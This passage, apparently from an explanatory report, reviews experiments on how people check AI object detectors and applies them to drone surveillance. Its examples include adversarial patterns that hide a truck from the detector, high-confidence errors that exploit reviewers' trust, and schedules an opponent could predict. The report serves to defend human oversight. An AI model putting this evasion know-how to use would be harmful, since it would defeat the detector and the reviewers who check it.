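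Real targets may be much rarer than one image in ten. Kunar cites an experiment in which people missed 7% of targets when targets appeared half the time, 16% when they appeared 10% of the time and 30% when they appeared 1% of the time. A reviewer looking for rare vehicles would probably miss more in either order, and nobody knows whether the gap between the orders would stay the same.

### Whether people search less carefully when help is coming

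A reviewer who knows that boxes will soon appear may only skim the plain frame. In *Is there a safety-net effect with computer-aided detection (CAD)?*, Du-Crow, Warren and colleagues (2019) tested this by having 52 non-experts search 100 synthetic breast images for clusters of small bright specks, once with no help and once with software marks that appeared after a first search.

Eye tracking worked for 48 of the participants and showed that they looked at less of the image before the marks appeared than they did when no marks were coming. So the objection is right about how people search. But compared with searching without help, participants did not find significantly fewer of the targets that the software failed to mark, and they found many more of the targets it did mark.

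Kunar argues that her results count against the objection, because people missed the fewest cancers when they searched first. But her experiment had no condition without any boxes, so it can't show whether the first search was as careful as an unaided one. Du-Crow and colleagues' experiment did allow that comparison. It found a less thorough search but no measurable harm, though it may have been too small to detect a modest loss.

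A unit could discourage skimming by scoring reviewers' first answers separately, though neither experiment tested this. If a reviewer kept missing trucks on the first count that the boxes then revealed, a supervisor would see it in the log.

### Sticking to the first answer

People who have already committed to an answer may also ignore a correct annotation. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, studied this with 19 veterinary radiologists, who checked 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the AI's output together with the image. The other eight recorded a provisional diagnosis first and could revise it after seeing the AI's output.

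These eight radiologists revised only 70 of their 10,560 judgements. Even when they had disagreed with the AI, they changed their minds only about 5% of the time. When the AI reported a finding, they agreed in 65% of cases, compared with 71% for the radiologists who saw its output from the start.

This independence had little effect on accuracy. Fogliato and colleagues looked separately at findings on which radiologists usually agree, where the correct answer is most certain. When the AI was wrong about those, the look-first group was right 66% of the time and the other group 62%. When the AI was right, the figures were 94% and 96%. The AI was much more often right than wrong, so the look-first group was slightly less accurate overall on these findings. If an opponent made the detector wrong more often, the balance would shift in favour of looking first.

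The look-first order didn't take longer either. Both groups spent about 190 seconds on an average case, though individuals varied so much that a real difference could have gone unnoticed. But these radiologists already had to answer 33 questions about each image. A reviewer who now glances at three boxes and presses "approve" would probably need more time if she first had to search the frame and click on every truck.

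Radiologists in the look-first group were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI, which is a reason to make the explanation in step 4 compulsory. But none of these experiments required people to explain their disagreements, so the effect of such a requirement is unknown. It could even backfire, since the radiologists in Bernstein and colleagues' chest X-ray study followed the AI's false alarms more often when they expected someone to keep a record of the AI's result.

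Someone else could settle the disagreement instead. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) compared the usual arrangement, where a person accepts or rejects the AI's advice, with one where the person and the AI judge independently and a second person decides when they disagree. The independent arrangement was more accurate in every dataset they examined. Their explanation is that people aren't good enough at telling correct advice from incorrect.

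A tie-break works better for a question such as "truck or tank?" than for a search. If the second person searched the whole frame from scratch, she might also miss the fourth truck and so outvote the colleague who had found it. She would do better to examine the disputed spot, because confirming a truck there is easier than finding it was.

### Marking everything that could be a target

The reviewer's second look doesn't have to use the detector's boxes. Software could instead mark every place worth checking, without judging what is there.

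In *Errors in visual search*, Li, Hulleman and Wolfe (2024) began by asking whether a second look helps. People searched for a T among Ls and saw each picture twice. Suppose someone misses 10% of the targets each time. If her misses are random, she will miss 1% of the targets both times. If she always overlooks the same targets, she will miss 10% both times, and the second look will find none of the targets she missed in the first.

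Misses were almost entirely random when the letters were clearly visible, but people tended to miss the same targets again when the letters were faint and the background was noisy. So a second look at the plain frame may recover a truck in the open that the reviewer happened to overlook, but is less likely to recover one in deep shade.

The researchers then tried three aids on the second viewing, each with about 20 people. A yellow dot that jumped around at random didn't reduce misses, and neither did an outlined square that moved across the picture in a spiral. Yellow boxes around all the letters reduced misses, mainly repeated ones. But they slowed people down by about 0.4 seconds when there was a T and 1.2 seconds when there wasn't, compared with a second viewing without boxes.

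A second paper by Li, Wolfe and Hulleman, *Errors in visual search* (2025), tracked the eyes of 20 students in each of two experiments to find out why the boxes worked. Each picture had 24 letters, and half of the pictures contained the target, a T. The boxes again reduced misses, but only for the faintest targets. The boxes drew people's eyes to faint letters they would otherwise have skipped. People had looked at most of the faint targets they still missed, but had not recognised them.

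The effect on search time was less consistent. In the first experiment, where half of the pictures had boxes, there was no clear delay. In the second, where a quarter did, people took longer to find the easier targets but not the faint ones. *Cueing directs attention towards visual search items, rather than enhancing their processing* (Hulleman, Li and Wolfe, 2025) adds that the boxes had no effect on speed or accuracy when there was no target.

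When a detector boxes only what it classifies as a truck, a missing box is evidence that no truck is there. In Li's experiments, every letter had a box, so the boxes didn't indicate which one was the T, and people had to examine them all. If the fourth truck on the farm road had a box of this kind, an adversarial pattern that kept the detector from classifying it as a truck would no longer lead the reviewer away from it.

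Marking everything in an aerial image is much harder. The software in the experiments already had the letters' positions, but on the farm road some program has to find the candidates. An obvious method is to lower the detector's threshold. If the pattern cut the fourth truck's confidence score from 0.8 to 0.1, a threshold of 0.05 would restore its box but also put boxes on many sheds and hay bales. If the pattern cut the score almost to zero, no usable threshold would help. A filter for unusual patches, like the one Jiang and Willett proposed, might still mark the truck. Nobody appears to have tested either method with reviewers of military imagery.

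An older technique needs no software. Li and colleagues mention that military surveillance officers used to divide large aerial photographs into a grid and mark off each part after examining it. Adversarial patterns can't interfere with this method, but it takes far longer, so it would suit a few important frames better than a continuous feed.

### Switches, softer marks and uncertain boxes

Some display changes would demand less of the reviewer than a full look-first order, and the simplest is a switch that hides the annotations. Kunar tested nearly the reverse in her on-request sessions, where people started without boxes and could ask for them, but did so on only 34% of trials. They asked about as often when there was no cancer as when there was one, so they didn't seem to know when they needed help.

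A switch on a military display would more likely start with the boxes on. If reviewers mostly leave such settings alone, they will rarely see the plain frame, and when they do, they will already know where the boxes were. In Gommers's study of images that the AI had assessed badly, whether the marks appeared at once or on request made almost no difference. A switch is still useful for looking underneath a box, but there is no evidence that it protects against missing the fourth truck.

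Software can also mark objects more subtly. Kneusel and Mozer (2016), in *Improving Human-Machine Cooperative Visual Search With Soft Highlighting*, replaced boxes with shading that reflected how confident the software was. In one experiment, 25 people had 15 seconds to find ten handwritten 2s among 100 digits. Digits appeared darker the more likely they were to be 2s. Even when the software was poor, people found 54% of the targets in the first half of the time, compared with 49% without shading. The researchers caution that they tried several ways of analysing this result. Shading also worked better than boxes in later experiments, which included natural images and a real neural network.

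This kind of shading could be worse than a box when someone is trying to fool the software, because it makes likely targets stand out partly by fading unlikely ones. If a printed pattern caused the software to miss the fourth truck, the display would make that truck fainter. A thin outline or a small dot beside each detected object would leave the rest of the picture unchanged, but Kneusel and Mozer did not test such marks against manipulation.

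A more recent idea is to show the uncertainty in the detector's estimate of an object's edges. Kassem Sbeyti, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *From Model Uncertainty to Human Attention*, had 120 people correct the position and size of boxes on street scenes. Half saw ordinary boxes, and the other half saw boxes coloured on a scale from blue, for low uncertainty about location, to red, for high uncertainty.

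With the colours, people took 24.8 seconds per image instead of 26.7, or 7.2% less time. Their boxes also fitted slightly better, with an average overlap score of 89.0% instead of 88.3%. The improvement was clearest on the harder images, and the time reduction across all images was only borderline statistically significant.

The May 2026 study supports using such colours to adjust existing boxes, but not to find objects without one, because it scored only objects that already had a box. When the researchers relabelled the 97 test images to get a better standard, they added 430 objects that the original labels had left out, nearly all of them distant or largely hidden cars. A colour scheme cannot mark such objects, because they have no box to colour.

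People also corrected blue boxes less often than the other group did. That is efficient if the software's high-confidence detections are correct, but an opponent could exploit it by causing the detector to make high-confidence errors. Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues suggest that the display should occasionally prompt people to check a blue box, but they have not tested this.

### Wider chips and random frames

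If the link carries only image chips, the reviewer can't look at the full frame first because she never receives it. The sender could leave a wider margin around each detected object to show her more of the surroundings. This proposal hasn't been tested, but the extra data it would require is easy to estimate.

Suppose a chip shows a patch of ground ten metres wide and takes up 10 kilobytes. Doubling its width would make it four times as large, and might reveal that a decoy has no shadow or tyre tracks. To show the fourth truck, forty metres behind the third, the chip would have to be about 90 metres wide and cover 81 times the area. At the same quality, it would take about 6.5 seconds to send on the 1-megabit link, while a heavily compressed full frame takes half a second. A modest margin therefore helps reviewers check the object in the chip, but a rough picture of the whole scene, sent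 alongside the sharp chips, would be better for finding other objects.

The drone could also send some full frames chosen at random, whatever the detector had found in them. This too is only a proposal, and it would work best against an omission that lasts. If the drone sends 2% of its frames in full and the fourth truck is missing from the detections in 100 of them, the chance that at least one of those 100 reaches the reviewer is

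1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87,

or 87%. Sending 4% would raise this to about 98%. For a truck that appears in only one frame, the chance is just the 2% or 4% itself.

The reviewer still has to notice the truck. If she overlooks it in 30% of plain frames, independently each time, the chance that she catches it at least once falls to about 76%. If the other three trucks have boxes and she misses the unboxed one 60% of the time, as in the worked example, the chance falls to 55%. Reviewers should therefore see the random frames without boxes, or at least look at each frame before its boxes appear.

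Li's results suggest that these figures are too high for a truck that is hard to see, because people tend to miss the same faint targets repeatedly. If a reviewer who overlooks the truck once will overlook it every time, the chances fall to about 61% without boxes and 35% with them. Sending the frames to different reviewers might help if they don't all overlook the same things.

The drone has to choose frames before any filter discards some of them, and it has to use a method the opponent can't predict. If it sent every fiftieth frame, someone who knew the schedule could tamper with the others. The chosen frames also have to be far enough apart in time for the scene to change. In video at 30 frames a second, 100 consecutive frames last just over three seconds, so two frames chosen from them might give a reviewer nearly identical pictures of a truck behind a tree.

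Random frames would also show how often the detector fails. If reviewers found 50 trucks in them and the detector had missed 5 of those, a unit could estimate the detector's miss rate at about 10%. The true rate would be higher if there were trucks that both had missed. If the estimated rate rose suddenly, the unit would have a reason to switch to the look-first order for every frame, even before knowing whether the cause was fog or a pattern on a roof.
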